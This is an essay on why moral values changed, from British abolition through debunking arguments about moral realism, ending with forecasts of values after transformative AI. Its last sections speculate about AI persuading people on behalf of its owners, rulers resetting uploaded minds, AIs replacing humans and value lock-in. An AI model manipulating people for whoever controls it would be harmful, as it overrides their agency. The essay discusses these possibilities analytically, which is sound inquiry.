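Members of Parliament had several chances to stop paying for the naval patrols against the slave trade. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Gwee and Tan on votes to end the patrols, which found that members supported the patrols mainly because they opposed slavery on principle. But opposing slavery on principle does not always mean believing in human equality. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the abolitionists, many of them Protestants outside the Church of England, cared less about foreigners than about ending corruption in English society, and saw the slave trade as one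 of that society's sins. The abolitionists also succeeded partly because mainstream politicians sometimes needed their votes.

### Who opposed slavery

A country can make a sacrifice even if most of the people demanding it lose little. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, studied who demanded abolition in Britain. They collected about 12,000 petitions against slavery and the slave trade that towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833, and compared them with the growth of industry in 9,134 parishes.

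Industrial parishes might have petitioned more for some reason unrelated to industry. Figueroa and Fouka therefore used the locations of coal deposits and fifteenth-century water mills, which abolitionists could not have influenced, to predict where industry would grow. Petitions increased more in places with more predicted industry. In a surviving 1806 petition from Manchester, manufacturers were the largest group of signatories and tended to sign before people in other occupations.

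Few manufacturers stood to lose money from abolition. Figueroa and Fouka found that only one manufacturer among the members of Parliament who debated abolition in 1833 had links to plantations, compared with 30% of the merchants, 15% of the gentry and 7% of those with noble titles. But economic interest does not explain all the votes. Nobles were less likely than merchants to have such links, yet were no more willing to abolish slavery.

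The groups also talked about morality differently. Figueroa and Fouka counted words about harm and fairness, and about loyalty and authority, in parliamentary speeches. Manufacturers used more harm and fairness words, even when slavery was not the subject, while nobles used fewer. Members' views on free trade did not predict how they voted, which suggests that manufacturers did not expect to profit from abolition.

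This evidence supports a material account, but not one in which people adopt whatever values make them richer. Industry gave more power to people who had little stake in slavery and already held values that condemned it. The evidence also changes the role of Huemer's reformers, because many in Britain owed their influence to owning factories rather than to unusual intelligence.

None of this explains why manufacturers held those values, or why Quakers, who began the campaign, held them most strongly. Huemer could still say that these people saw the truth sooner than others. But his explanation would then depend on industry to give them power, and historians can describe the whole process without deciding whether these people's beliefs were true.

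### Whether abolition was an accident

Perhaps neither moral truth nor economic growth made abolition likely. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed about the subject, does not think it was inevitable. In his book *Moral Capital* (2006), he argues that many British people disliked slavery for decades but did little about it until the American Revolution. Britons and Americans then accused each other of hypocrisy over slavery, and after Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade became a way to show that its empire still deserved respect. If the war had gone differently, the abolition campaign might have started much later or remained small.

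In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says he used to be more sceptical about the influence of movements such as the Enlightenment and evangelical Christianity, but now thinks they deepened an existing dislike of slavery. He also says campaigners concentrated on making people look at something they already knew about and preferred to ignore. This fits poorly with the idea that abolitionists discovered a moral truth others had missed.

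If Brown is right about Britain, his argument also matters for explaining abolition elsewhere, because many countries did not decide independently. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with ending about 80% of the Atlantic slave trade, and say that Brazil in 1850 and Cuba in 1867 stopped importing slaves under British coercion. This weakens Huemer's argument that local accidents cannot explain abolition because it would be too great a coincidence for every country to have its own. A historian who counts every abolition as separate evidence, for moral truth or for the effects of industry, is partly counting one British campaign many times.

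But abolition also had sources outside Britain. Quakers in Philadelphia helped found an antislavery society in 1775, and Vermont outlawed slavery in 1777, both before the British campaign began. These places were close to Britain in religion and culture, so they are not fully independent examples either. Haiti is a better example, because people enslaved there began a successful revolt in 1791. Russia freed its serfs in 1861, when most of its people were still farmers. Given these other sources of pressure, slavery would probably have faced serious challenges somewhere even if British politicians had ignored it.

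That does not mean slavery would have disappeared everywhere. Nazi Germany used millions of forced labourers in an advanced industrial economy, so industry and slavery can coexist, at least for a while. If Britain, the strongest naval power of the nineteenth century, had defended the slave trade instead of attacking it, legal slavery might have lasted much longer in some countries.

Chance explains liberalisation in general less convincingly. Different people campaigned against torture, for women's votes and against colonial rule, often decades apart. One lucky campaign could explain one of these changes, but explaining them all would take many lucky campaigns. Fewer would be needed if each victory made the next easier, as Hopster and Cofnas suggest. In that case, an accident in the 1780s may have influenced much more than slavery.

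## Whether a material explanation leaves room for moral truth

Wealth, industry and some luck explain a good deal of why people stopped accepting slavery. Even if they explained all of it, and the rest of the liberalisation trend too, it would not follow that people discovered no moral truth, or that there was none to discover. Someone can believe a true thing for a bad reason, so explaining why a belief spread is different from finding out whether it is true. The explanation may still take away much of the reason anyone had for believing it, and philosophers disagree about how much.

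### Korsgaard's objection and Morris's answer

In *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, her response to Morris's lectures, Korsgaard (2015) distinguishes the "positive values" a society holds from the "real moral values" people ought to hold. Obedience to a god-king was a positive value in ancient Egypt, but records of what Egyptians believed could not show whether anyone had a duty to obey him.

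Korsgaard objects that people can't live by their values while seeing them only as products of energy capture. On Morris's account, a belief in hierarchy is useful because it makes farmers obey even when no soldier is watching. They do so because they think obedience is right. A farmer who saw this belief only as an attitude that suits societies with plenty of grain would have little reason to obey when he could get away with disobeying.

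The objection fits Korsgaard's earlier view of moral motivation. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010), she argues that biologists who find the beginnings of morality in animals neglect "normative self-government", the capacity to be moved by the thought that you ought to do something. A chimpanzee may share food out of something like kindness, but Korsgaard doubts that it ever does so because it thinks it should.

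Morris rejects her distinction. He thinks there are no real moral values beyond the ones people hold, and that the distinction worth making is between the core concerns evolution gave everyone and the forms these take in particular societies. If he is right, there is no further question of whether the farmers' version of fairness was really fair.

Korsgaard's objection is doubtful as a prediction about psychology, since parents who learn that natural selection made them love their children don't usually stop loving them. The objection is much stronger as a point about making decisions. Suppose a father in a newly industrial town is wondering whether to send his daughter to school. He might learn from Morris's theory that in forty years most of his neighbours will approve of educated women. He can't use that forecast to decide whether to send her unless he has some reason to think their opinions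 will be better than his own.

### Street's dilemma

Morris could accept all this and still doubt that there are real moral values, or that anyone could know them. The best-known argument for such doubts is in Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Street argues against the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. She asks how natural selection, which helped form our values, could be related to such truths.

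People nearly everywhere think that they have a reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have endangered themselves and attacked their young, so they would have left few descendants. Street thinks selection shaped moral opinions indirectly, by acting on older and simpler tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, that later influenced what people judged to be right. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and the mothers soon mate with the killers. Street expects that human morality would be very different if humans had evolved to behave this way.

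A moral realist has to say whether natural selection pushed people toward moral truth. If it did not, Street argues, people could arrive at moral truth only by luck, as if they had set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat. The realist may reply that people can correct their values by thinking about them. Street answers that people can test their value judgements only against other value judgements, so if selection distorted all of them, reflection has nothing reliable to start from.

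Selection might instead have pushed people toward moral truth because ancestors who grasped it survived better, but Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation. A simpler one is that parents who felt they should care for their children did so, and more of those children lived. This would hold whether or not parents have any such duty. It also explains why people so readily favour their own group over outsiders. If that favouritism is a mistake, an ability to see moral truth can hardly have produced it.

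### From natural selection to energy

Street accepts that culture and history, as well as natural selection, have shaped values, and her argument does not depend on genes. We can restate it with Morris's causes. Farming societies did better if they believed in hierarchy, and societies that used coal and oil did better if they believed in equality, but we can't tell from this who was right.

The claim that success came from seeing the truth is even harder to defend here. Farming and industrial societies prospered with opposite views of political hierarchy, so at least one of them prospered while mistaken, unless hierarchy was right for farmers and is wrong for us. Some realists would accept that, since what is right can depend on circumstances. But they would then have to say that the pharaoh's subjects were right about their duties, which is very different from Huemer's view that slavery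 was always unjust.

The material version is weaker than Street's in another respect. Morris uses energy to explain how people interpret fairness, not why they care about it. Someone who learns that grain farming explains the belief in hierarchy can still ask whether hierarchy is fair, because the explanation doesn't discredit their concern for fairness. They would have to doubt all their values at once only if Street's original argument also held. Energy also explains only part of the variation in values, and an explanation can't debunk beliefs that it doesn't explain.

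A material explanation can weaken Huemer's historical argument without showing that its conclusion is false. Suppose you are 50% confident that there are moral truths people can detect, and you think liberalisation was four times as likely if there are. Learning that liberalisation happened should raise your confidence to 80%. If you then find that wealth and industry would have produced the same liberalisation either way, you should go back to 50%. You have no reason to go lower, because the material explanation only removes evidence for moral truths. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, similarly holds that convergence on liberalism doesn't by itself support either realism or antirealism.

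Cofnas rejects moral facts in the end because he thinks we can explain moral beliefs without them. He admits that existing explanations, including his own, only speculate about how people *could* have formed their beliefs, but he thinks this is enough. That seems insufficient, because a possible explanation without moral knowledge would not make moral facts superfluous if the true explanation involved it.

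Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is much less vulnerable to debunking arguments than moral truth is. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, point out that nobody would try to debunk the rules of etiquette by showing that different attitudes would have given us different rules, since our attitudes make them the rules. CEV also depends on attitudes. If humans had evolved like lions, they would have had a different CEV, but they would not have been wrong about ours.

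### Replies from realists

In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the claim that natural selection pushed people toward moral truth and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. Even if he is right, a realist who accepts Morris's account would still have to show that energy capture also pushed people toward moral truth.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, answers Street by considering what follows if a normative claim is true and what follows if it is false. For example, if pain is usually bad, evolution has led us to a true belief by making us hate pain. If it isn't, many of our values are mistaken, and a realist can admit that. Skarsaune concludes that evolution doesn't add to the worries realists already had about moral knowledge in either case. The reply is consistent but offers little comfort. Applied to hierarchy, it implies that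 industrial societies were lucky if hierarchy is unjust and farmers were lucky if it isn't, but it doesn't help us find out which group was right.

Another common reply, set out in a Harvard course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), is that if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. Whether a fossil gives us any reason to believe in dinosaurs would then depend on our attitudes, which is hard to accept. The material version largely avoids this problem because energy capture seems to have changed people's opinions of kings far more than their willingness to trust what they see. Morris can therefore explain away the belief in hierarchy without undermining the archaeology his explanation depends on.

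Some realists hold that moral facts are ordinary natural facts, which people could learn about as they learn about fires and predators. Street replies that the realist must then explain which natural facts are the moral ones and how evolution helped us pick them out. If our attitudes determine which facts are moral, she no longer counts the view as realist. Her example is the philosopher Peter Railton's account of a person's good. Roughly, what is good for Ann is what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. A long life might be good for her by this standard, but it could stop being good for her if her attitudes changed enough. Whether or not this view counts as realist, Street's dilemma leaves out Railton's account of how ordinary social conflict could push a society's norms toward what is right.

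### How neglected interests could change norms

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, begins with Lonnie, who feels ill while travelling and craves milk, which makes him worse. Later he happens to drink some 7-Up and recovers. After a few more trips he wants clear drinks whenever he feels ill, though he has never worked out why they help. Trial and error has moved his wants closer to his interests. Railton thinks this happens often, though people can also live their whole lives without noticing what is good for them.

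He then defines what is morally right as what people would rationally approve if they had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. A society can fall short of this standard by neglecting some group, just as Lonnie neglected his need for the right drink. Railton argues that societies get feedback too:

1. A social arrangement gives little weight to the interests of some group.
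2. Members of the group become discontented, although they may not yet think the arrangement unjust. They lose morale, work badly or stop respecting authority.
3. If they get the chance to organise, they press for better treatment, often with allies.
4. The society changes its rules and norms to give their interests more weight, which brings it closer to what is right.

Railton's examples include rebellions against feudal estates and movements for the vote, religious freedom and collective bargaining. Huemer's reformers use moral intuition to see that a practice is wrong, but Railton's process can start before anyone believes the practice is wrong. Neglect causes discontent, which helps to explain why people later believe that they have suffered an injustice.

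This fits the material account surprisingly well. Railton expects repression, isolation or upbringing to keep many groups quiet, and new resources or opportunities to make those groups harder to ignore. He accepts that oppressive societies can do well economically under some conditions of production, and Morris says much the same about farming societies. Railton also notes that discontented groups often want to restore their old rights rather than overturn the system, like the Russian peasants who hoped for a better tsar. Energy capture could then help to explain *when* a neglected group is heard, while the neglect explains what the group asks for.

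Railton expects at most an uneven trend toward including groups that can mobilise to some degree. He does not claim that history always moves in the right direction. Plantation slavery in the Americas, for example, began late and lasted for centuries. He predicts that norms will come closest to the standard where nearly everyone can harm everyone else, as with violence, theft and broken promises, and will lag where one side has much more power, as with slavery, caste and the position of women. Morris's foragers fit this prediction, although Railton doesn't discuss them. They can gang up on a would-be chief or walk away from him, and they have little political hierarchy.

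A sceptic could give the same explanation without moral terms. People dislike bad treatment and resist it when they can, and saying that the treatment was wrong seems to add nothing. Railton answers this kind of objection with an analogy from chemistry. Chemists still use valence to explain how atoms combine, even though physicists can explain valence by the structure of the atom. In the same way, moral rightness could consist of facts about interests and still explain something.

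The comparison works only if societies face more pressure the further they depart from equal concern, and that is uncertain. Powerful groups also become discontented, and they may press for more than an equal share, as American planters did when they went to war to keep their slaves. Such pressure pushes norms to reflect the balance of power, and those norms match Railton's standard only where people are about equally able to cause disruption.

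### Those who cannot resist

Animals are the clearest case of having interests without the power to defend them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a way of keeping hens gives each of 100 people one unit of benefit and does two units of harm to each of 400 hens. If we count every interest equally, it does 800 units of harm for 100 units of benefit. But hens cannot strike or riot, so the only pressure comes from the people who benefit, and the practice is secure.

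Now suppose some of these people care about hens so much that the practice leaves each of them two units worse off overall. Once 34 of the 100 feel this way, they lose 68 units while the other 66 gain 66, so the balance of human interests favours reform. The result would be the same whether there were four hens or four million. Railton's feedback depends on how much people mind, which may have little to do with how much the hens suffer.

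Railton sees a similar problem with children and future generations, who also cannot mobilise. He says that to explain why anyone presses for their interests, we need to know how people come to include others within their own interests, but he says little about how this happens. Hens depend entirely on the sympathy of another species, while children have parents and will one day be able to complain for themselves.

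He might answer that his theory doesn't cover animals. He writes that moral thinkers have come to reject any limit on moral concern "short of the species", and describes his own standpoint as impartial but human. In that case, the treatment of hens is not a failure by his standard. But the standard is supposed to cover everyone affected, and hens can be harmed, so the reason for excluding them isn't obvious. If animals do count, the process he describes could make a society increasingly fair to humans without changing factory farming.

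Railton does offer a way to criticise such a society. He says we should question a moral intuition, however firmly held, if pressure from neglected interests had no significant part in producing it. The belief that factory farming is acceptable does badly on this test because the animals could not influence it. So does the belief that peasants should obey their masters, insofar as masters taught it to people who could not safely object. The belief that women should have the vote does better because women campaigned for it. Street's argument casts doubt on all our values, whereas this test gives us reason to trust some more than others. But the test assumes that equal concern for interests is the right standard, which someone who sincerely believes in hierarchy will not accept.

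### Whether moral knowledge would settle what to do

Railton also accepts that a person may know what is right and have no reason to do it. David Hume imagined a "sensible knave" who cheats whenever he would benefit. Railton's knave can agree that his attitude is unjust and ask why he should care. Railton thinks the knave still ought to be just, even if he would gain nothing from it.

In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) raises a more general doubt about whether the moral realism in Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) gives people what they wanted from moral truth. Williamson argues that people often state mind-independent truths about value and know many of them. Street had described two communities whose word "good" picks out different natural properties, and concluded that no standard independent of their attitudes could show whose sense of the word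 was better. Williamson replies that both communities may still be stating mind-independent truths. Clarke-Doane agrees, and thinks this sort of realism is easy to defend.

Suppose one community uses the word "ought", and another uses a similar word, "ought*", for a different property. People ought to kill one person to save five, but they ought* not to. Both communities could know every fact about both properties and still disagree about whether to kill the one. A visitor who learned both words would know that he ought to kill the one and ought* not to, and would still have to choose.

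Clarke-Doane accepts that we ought to be guided by what we ought to do, but this doesn't help the visitor decide what to do, because we also ought* to be guided by what we ought* to do. Nor does it help if "ought" picks out the more natural property, meaning one that marks a deeper division in the world. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund, in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods. Nobody would conclude that one community has better taste because its favourite foods happen to share a chemical element.

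Another reply is that knowing what you ought to do is the same as settling what to do. Clarke-Doane asks what "settling" means here. If it is one more fact, there will be a matching fact about settling*, and the same problem arises. If it is a commitment to act, then the commitment settles what to do, and knowledge alone does not. He also suspects that people can often do without moral knowledge. To decide to help a drowning child, you need to know that he is drowning and that you can reach him, but not that helping would be good.

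Morris's societies might be a real case of this kind. Perhaps a farmer who calls an arrangement "just" means that everyone does the duties of their station, while a modern professor means that everyone has equal standing. Each could know many truths about justice in their own sense. A villager who moved to the city could learn both sets of truths, and the history of energy capture that produced the two meanings, and still not know how to treat his wife.

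Many people will feel that once you grant that you ought to do something, all things considered, there is no further question about whether to do it. Even if Clarke-Doane is right, his argument doesn't favour the material account over its rivals, because it applies equally to moral truths that people discover by intuition. It would make moral truth less useful as an endpoint for history, since a society that had learned every moral truth would still have to decide whether to live by them.

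### Which claims fit together

Why values changed is a separate question from what, if anything, makes them correct. The table shows which answers to the two questions are compatible. Its last column uses the strictest material account, in which moral facts played no part in the change.

| | Values changed because people detected moral truth | Material conditions changed values, and moral facts played no part |
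|---|---|---|
| There are independent moral truths, and people know some of them | Consistent | Consistent, but the knowledge must have come from somewhere other than the causes of the change |
| There are independent moral truths, but nobody knows any | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Moral truths are facts about people's interests | Consistent | Consistent only if neglected interests did nothing to cause the change |
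| There are no moral truths | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Humanity has a coherent extrapolated volition | Consistent | Consistent |

The two causal accounts can both be true unless each is meant as all or most of the explanation. Wealth may have given people the schooling and leisure to notice moral truths, or industry may have given neglected groups the power to make others notice those truths.

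Someone can therefore accept Morris's full explanation of why farmers defended slavery and industrial societies condemn it, and still agree with Huemer that it was always wrong. They would need some other reason for thinking so, such as an argument from fairness that they would find convincing however their society got its energy.

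## What each account predicts for the distant future

The mechanisms that may have changed people's values in the past all depended on conditions that could end. In Huemer's account, reformers passed improved values on to the next generation. In Inglehart's, children who grew up secure replaced their less secure parents, and in Morris's, societies did well or badly depending on how they organised human work. If machines do the work, people stop dying of old age, and parents can choose what their children will care about, these mechanisms will no longer operate as they did. An account could therefore explain the past 10,000 years correctly without helping us predict the next 10,000.

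### A strict standard for convergence

*Convergence and Compromise*, a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, doubts that reflection would lead people to agree. It asks whether humanity will reach what it calls widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, in which most people with power agree about what makes the future good, are right about it, and want to bring it about. A world where everyone shares a mistaken ideology would not qualify, nor would one where everyone knows what would be best but prefers to pursue their own interests.

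Moorhouse and MacAskill are looking for people with an unusual motive, who would change what they are doing if they learned that something else was better. Alice lacks this motive if she devotes her life to helping the poor because she thinks this is the best thing she can do, but would carry on even after learning that it isn't.

Antirealists can use the same standard. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) suggests that they replace talk of the correct moral view with talk of the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. The question is then close to whether history will reach CEV, except that each antirealist judges the outcome by their own ideal preferences instead of humanity's. The series defines a "mostly great" future as one that achieves at least half the value of the best feasible future. The best feasible future is the one humanity would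 get if things went exceptionally well.

### Better advice, greater wealth and more patience

Superintelligent AI might help people agree. Each person could run billions of simulations of themselves that think for millions of years from different starting points, then compare the results. Factual errors and obvious mistakes would cause far fewer disputes. But people may not want this help. Politicians today mostly choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill think many people would use AI in the same way, for example by asking how best to serve their religion without asking whether it is true.

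Other people might get open-ended advice and ignore it. Suppose you are choosing a birthday present for your partner, and you suspect that after many years of reflection you could no longer justify favouring them over a stranger. You would probably still buy the present. An AI could try to explain the argument, but an argument that would persuade you after a million years of thought may mean nothing to you now. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

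People who take a medicine without understanding its chemistry can still see that other patients recovered. They can't look at a society that took an AI's moral advice and see that the advice worked unless they already know what a good result would be.

Wealth might help because selfish wants run out sooner than generous ones. Suppose each extra dollar Cara spends on herself is worth less to her than the last, while every dollar she gives away is worth the same small amount to her. The two become equal once she has spent $10 million on herself. With $5 million she gives nothing away. With $20 million she gives half, and with $10 billion she gives 99.9%. If AI makes people millions of times richer, even those with only a faint wish to do good could spend nearly all their money on it.

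Moorhouse and MacAskill accept part of this argument but point out that some selfish desires have no limit. A person may think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, collect galaxies for the sake of owning them, or want more monuments than a rival has. Today's billionaires also don't behave much like Cara. Their combined wealth of about $16 trillion would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return. This is only weak evidence, since some may plan to give much more later.

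Patience could also favour good values. People who care about future generations as much as their own have more reason to save. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year, but one reinvests everything while the other spends most of its return, so its wealth grows by only 1%. After a century, the patient group owns 98% of their combined wealth. But someone can be patient and still selfish or badly mistaken. The process also takes time, and people may make the most important decisions before it has much effect.

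### A moral truth that nobody likes

Moral realism makes agreement more likely, but it may make people less willing to act on what they agree about. If moral truth doesn't depend on what people want, most of them may find it strange or even repellent. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider two views of moral belief. Internalists think that believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If they are right, people who suspected that they would have to give up a great deal might refuse to learn the truth, much as people avoid lectures about giving to charity. Externalists think that a person can believe an act is wrong and not care, in which case everyone could learn the truth and behave as before.

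Under antirealism, what is good by your own standard can't be as remote from what you want as it could be under realism. But because ethics has free parameters, there is little reason to expect other people's reflection to end in the same place as yours.

The argument against realists depends heavily on the guess that moral truth is alien. People have also made sacrifices for their moral beliefs, as Britain did when it gave up the slave trade. But that sacrifice was small compared with giving up most of what you own or becoming a different kind of being.

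Even people who agreed and cared could fail. They might go extinct, or competition might shape the future so strongly that nobody really chooses it. False beliefs might spread because they are catchy. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine ideas so infectious that almost anyone who considers them adopts them and can never give them up. An early lock-in could also settle the most important questions before people have thought about them.

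Moorhouse and MacAskill consider widespread convergence unlikely, and put more hope in a minority that finds the right view and bargains with everyone else. Suppose most people want a pleasant society in the Milky Way and care little about other galaxies, while a few utilitarians want as much happiness as possible anywhere. The majority can keep the Milky Way and leave the rest to the utilitarians, and each group gets nearly everything it wants. But if both groups want every galaxy, they have little to trade. Bargaining can also go wrong if one group extorts concessions by threatening to create things that another group hates. And if only a few people hold power, there may be nobody with the right view among them.

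MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. These arguments first raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and he then settled on 5% to 10%. The estimate is an average over many possible futures. If every future achieved either 90% of the possible value or almost none, it would imply a 6% to 11% chance of a future that achieves 90%. It is a personal judgement, not a result derived from a model. MacAskill thinks the future could be wonderful by present standards and still fall far short of the best, so his low estimate doesn't mean that the future will probably be grim.

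### When societies no longer need workers

A material explanation of liberal values gives little reason to expect them to last. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if societies became liberal because liberal societies did better economically, we shouldn't expect the trend to continue once human labour has no economic value.

Morris expects an enormous change but says little about its direction. In a second interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that scores on his index of social development had risen by about 900 points since the ice age, and would reach about 5,000 within a century if recent trends continued. He compared people today with hunter-gatherers who learn that their economy will grow thirtyfold. The hunter-gatherers could understand the number, but not that such growth would require ploughs, permanent villages and kings, and would destroy everything they held dear. Morris also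 warned that the forecast is uncertain, because development has sometimes stagnated or fallen for centuries.

Noosphere89, a commenter who prefers Morris's account to CEV and moral truth, makes much more specific predictions. They expect AI to automate away human work within 20 to 30 years at most, which is slower than many forecasts from late 2026. People would then accept more economic and political inequality than in any earlier society, including farming ones. Poor countries could no longer catch up by selling their labour, and the rich would already own the natural resources. The richest people could buy land, defend it with robots and take over the powers of states. With automated forces, rulers would no longer need to keep soldiers and police on their side. Noosphere89 expects the Old Deal to return in a far more extreme form, with rulers as far above everyone else as the gods of mythology.

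Morris's theory helps explain why such inequality might arise, but not why people would approve of it. Belief in hierarchy helped farming societies because it got people to dig canals and pay taxes. Robots would dig the canals whatever people believed. An egalitarian society and a royalist one could then be equally productive, so competition between them would favour neither set of values.

Competition might still favour societies that spend as little as possible on people who produce nothing, because they would have more to invest. But that would reward indifference to people, whereas under the Old Deal rulers also had duties. A reader of the comment similarly argued that kings needed subjects to feed them and fight their wars, but someone who commands superhuman AI would hardly need subjects at all. Noosphere89 agreed that rulers would not need to keep unproductive people alive, and replied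 that most of the forecast would hold even if AIs had replaced humans. The forecast would then no longer be about human values.

Noosphere89 relies partly on persuasion and control to explain why people would accept their position. AI might eventually persuade huge numbers of people to do what its owners want. Rulers could use genetic engineering and other technology to give citizens convenient values. Many citizens might also be uploads (human minds running on computers), and a ruler could reset an upload and try again whenever persuasion failed. These methods might work, but values would then follow the wishes of whoever controlled the technology, and energy capture would explain very little about them.

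The wealth account's predictions depend on who gets the money. If AI made everyone secure, Inglehart's theory suggests that people would care more about autonomy and put up with less authority, the opposite of what Noosphere89 expects. Hanson expects people to become poorer. His review of Morris's book, *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems* (2015), describes a future economy of brain emulations (computer copies of human minds) in which wages fall until they barely cover the cost of staying alive. Hanson thinks this would reverse the changes in values that wealth produced.

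Hanson also explains why selection could become stronger. Foragers had thousands of generations in which successful groups could replace others, and farmers had hundreds. Industrial societies have had fewer than a dozen, and most of their members are too rich for a small disadvantage to ruin them. Hanson therefore doubts that selection produced today's liberal values. Emulations could run much faster than human brains, so they could go through many generations in a short time, and fierce competition could eliminate those with unhelpful values.

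Noosphere89 expects inequality between men and women to keep falling, because sex would make no difference to anyone's economic usefulness. Morris's theory only partly supports this. Automation would remove the last of the old reasons for male authority, but it would also remove a reason for equality, since employers would no longer gain from having twice as many workers to choose from. If gender roles stop affecting how well a society does, they could fade away or survive as a tradition.

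Noosphere89 is least confident in their prediction about violence. They expect wars to become even less worthwhile compared with trade and settled borders, but attacks on individuals might become more acceptable, because a person with a stored backup would be very hard to kill permanently. Murder and serious assault rates could then diverge. If Morris's trend continued, people would instead become even less tolerant of violence than they are now. But automation would weaken one cause of that trend, because rulers would no longer need living, taxable subjects.

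Finally, Noosphere89 thinks the distant future depends heavily on acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate still cooperate because each predicts what the other will do. Past governments could hold only the territory their armies could reach before a rebellion succeeded. If acausal trade lets AIs escape this limit, their values could be more arbitrary, and a lock-in might affect the whole reachable universe. If it doesn't, Noosphere89 thinks material conditions will constrain values and lock-in won't matter. That last conclusion doesn't follow, because a lock-in confined to Earth would still matter a great deal to everyone living there.

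### Selection among the stars

Values can also spread because the people who hold them take over more territory. Buhler (2023), in *What values will control the Future?*, a series of posts, applies this idea to civilisations that expand through space. One post, *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference to what will happen*, lists seven conditions that a civilisation must meet to do what is objectively best:

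1. There is a moral truth.
2. It is possible to find this truth and recognise it.
3. The civilisation finds something that it recognises as a moral truth.
4. Its members accept what they have found, however counterintuitive it is.
5. They have not made a moral mistake, so what they have found really is the truth.
6. They succeed in acting on it.
7. They never drift away from it.

If each of the seven conditions has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all seven hold is about 48%. Buhler thinks the chance is much lower.

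The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that a civilisation may need to be good at philosophy, and generally act on its conclusions, to become truly powerful. The last five conditions might then be met together. If that group and each of the first two conditions have a 90% chance, the total probability rises to 73%. Buhler had not seriously considered this possibility and found the argument partly persuasive. But it conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Another commenter objected that science and logic made the West powerful without making it good, since its rise involved genocide, colonisation and eventually factory farming.

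One critic pointed out that moral facts sometimes influence humans even though humans fail most of these conditions, which is a good objection to Buhler's title. If there are moral facts that people can detect, a civilisation might follow them sometimes, or follow some of them always, and have a better future as a result.

Buhler also argues that civilisations that follow moral truth may lose to others that don't. Suppose Denmark wants to fill space with whatever is truly valuable and avoid creating anything bad, while France wants only as much territory as possible. The Danes have to spend some of their resources making sure their colonies do good, but the French can spend everything on ships and weapons.

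A small difference in growth rates can matter if it lasts long enough. Suppose the two countries start with equal territory, and France grows by 10% each period while Denmark grows by 9%. Denmark's share falls from 50% to 29% after 100 periods, and to about 1% after 500, even if neither country conquers the other and no one changes their mind.

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), another of Buhler's posts, distinguishes selection between civilisations from selection within each of them. Buhler expects selection within a civilisation to matter much more, unless an early lock-in stops it. But there is a good reason why both might be weak, which the post also gives. Colonising space is useful for almost any goal, so groups with different values could claim territory equally fast and decide later what to do with it. Buhler cites Carl Shulman, who argued in 2012 that agents who want to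 create rich, happy lives would expand nearly as eagerly as agents who want only to expand.

The technology might make this easy. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output could send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies. The spacecraft could carry AI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base and a radio telescope, then wait for instructions. The Danes could launch theirs at once and then spend centuries thinking. Since nothing travels faster than light, the French could not gain much by being greedier. The Danes would fall behind only if they hesitated to launch, for instance because they feared that the colonies would end in war or great suffering.

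Selection may also weaken behind the frontier. A commenter on Buhler's moral truth post noted that most people in a mature civilisation would live in its interior. Even if they descended from fast expanders, they would no longer have to expand, so values that favour survival and careful use of resources could do better there. The commenter added that a group that puts all its surplus into expansion has none left for competition among its members. Buhler's argument is still a strong reason not to assume that the best values will prevail, but the size of the selection effect is very uncertain.

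### People who choose their own values

All these forecasts assume that values change for reasons nobody fully controls, but MacAskill thinks new technology could let people choose their own values and those of their successors. A religious believer could make their faith immune to evidence, or a party member could prove their loyalty by making it permanent. Parents and companies could design new minds, biological or digital, that agree with them.

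Digital minds could undermine several explanations of past changes in values. Inglehart's generational replacement depends on older people dying and younger ones growing up differently. Railton's feedback depends on people resenting bad treatment, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that designers could make digital minds that enjoy servitude and never complain. Even if the arrangement were wrong, there would be no discontent to push anyone to change it.

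Choice also creates a problem for an AI that tries to give people what they want. Suppose each generation changes its children's values by 5 points in the same direction on some scale, and would approve of any change of up to 10 points. After twenty generations, values have moved 100 points, and the first generation would have rejected the result. An AI that follows people's current wishes will help with every step, and may itself influence which steps they want. Yudkowsky's proposal avoids some of this by extrapolating the wishes of people now alive, but that gives one generation special authority over all the others.

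The other danger is that values stop changing. MacAskill counts values as locked in if many different values might have prevailed among powerful actors before some date, but far fewer might afterwards. A locked-in society can therefore still change within narrow limits.

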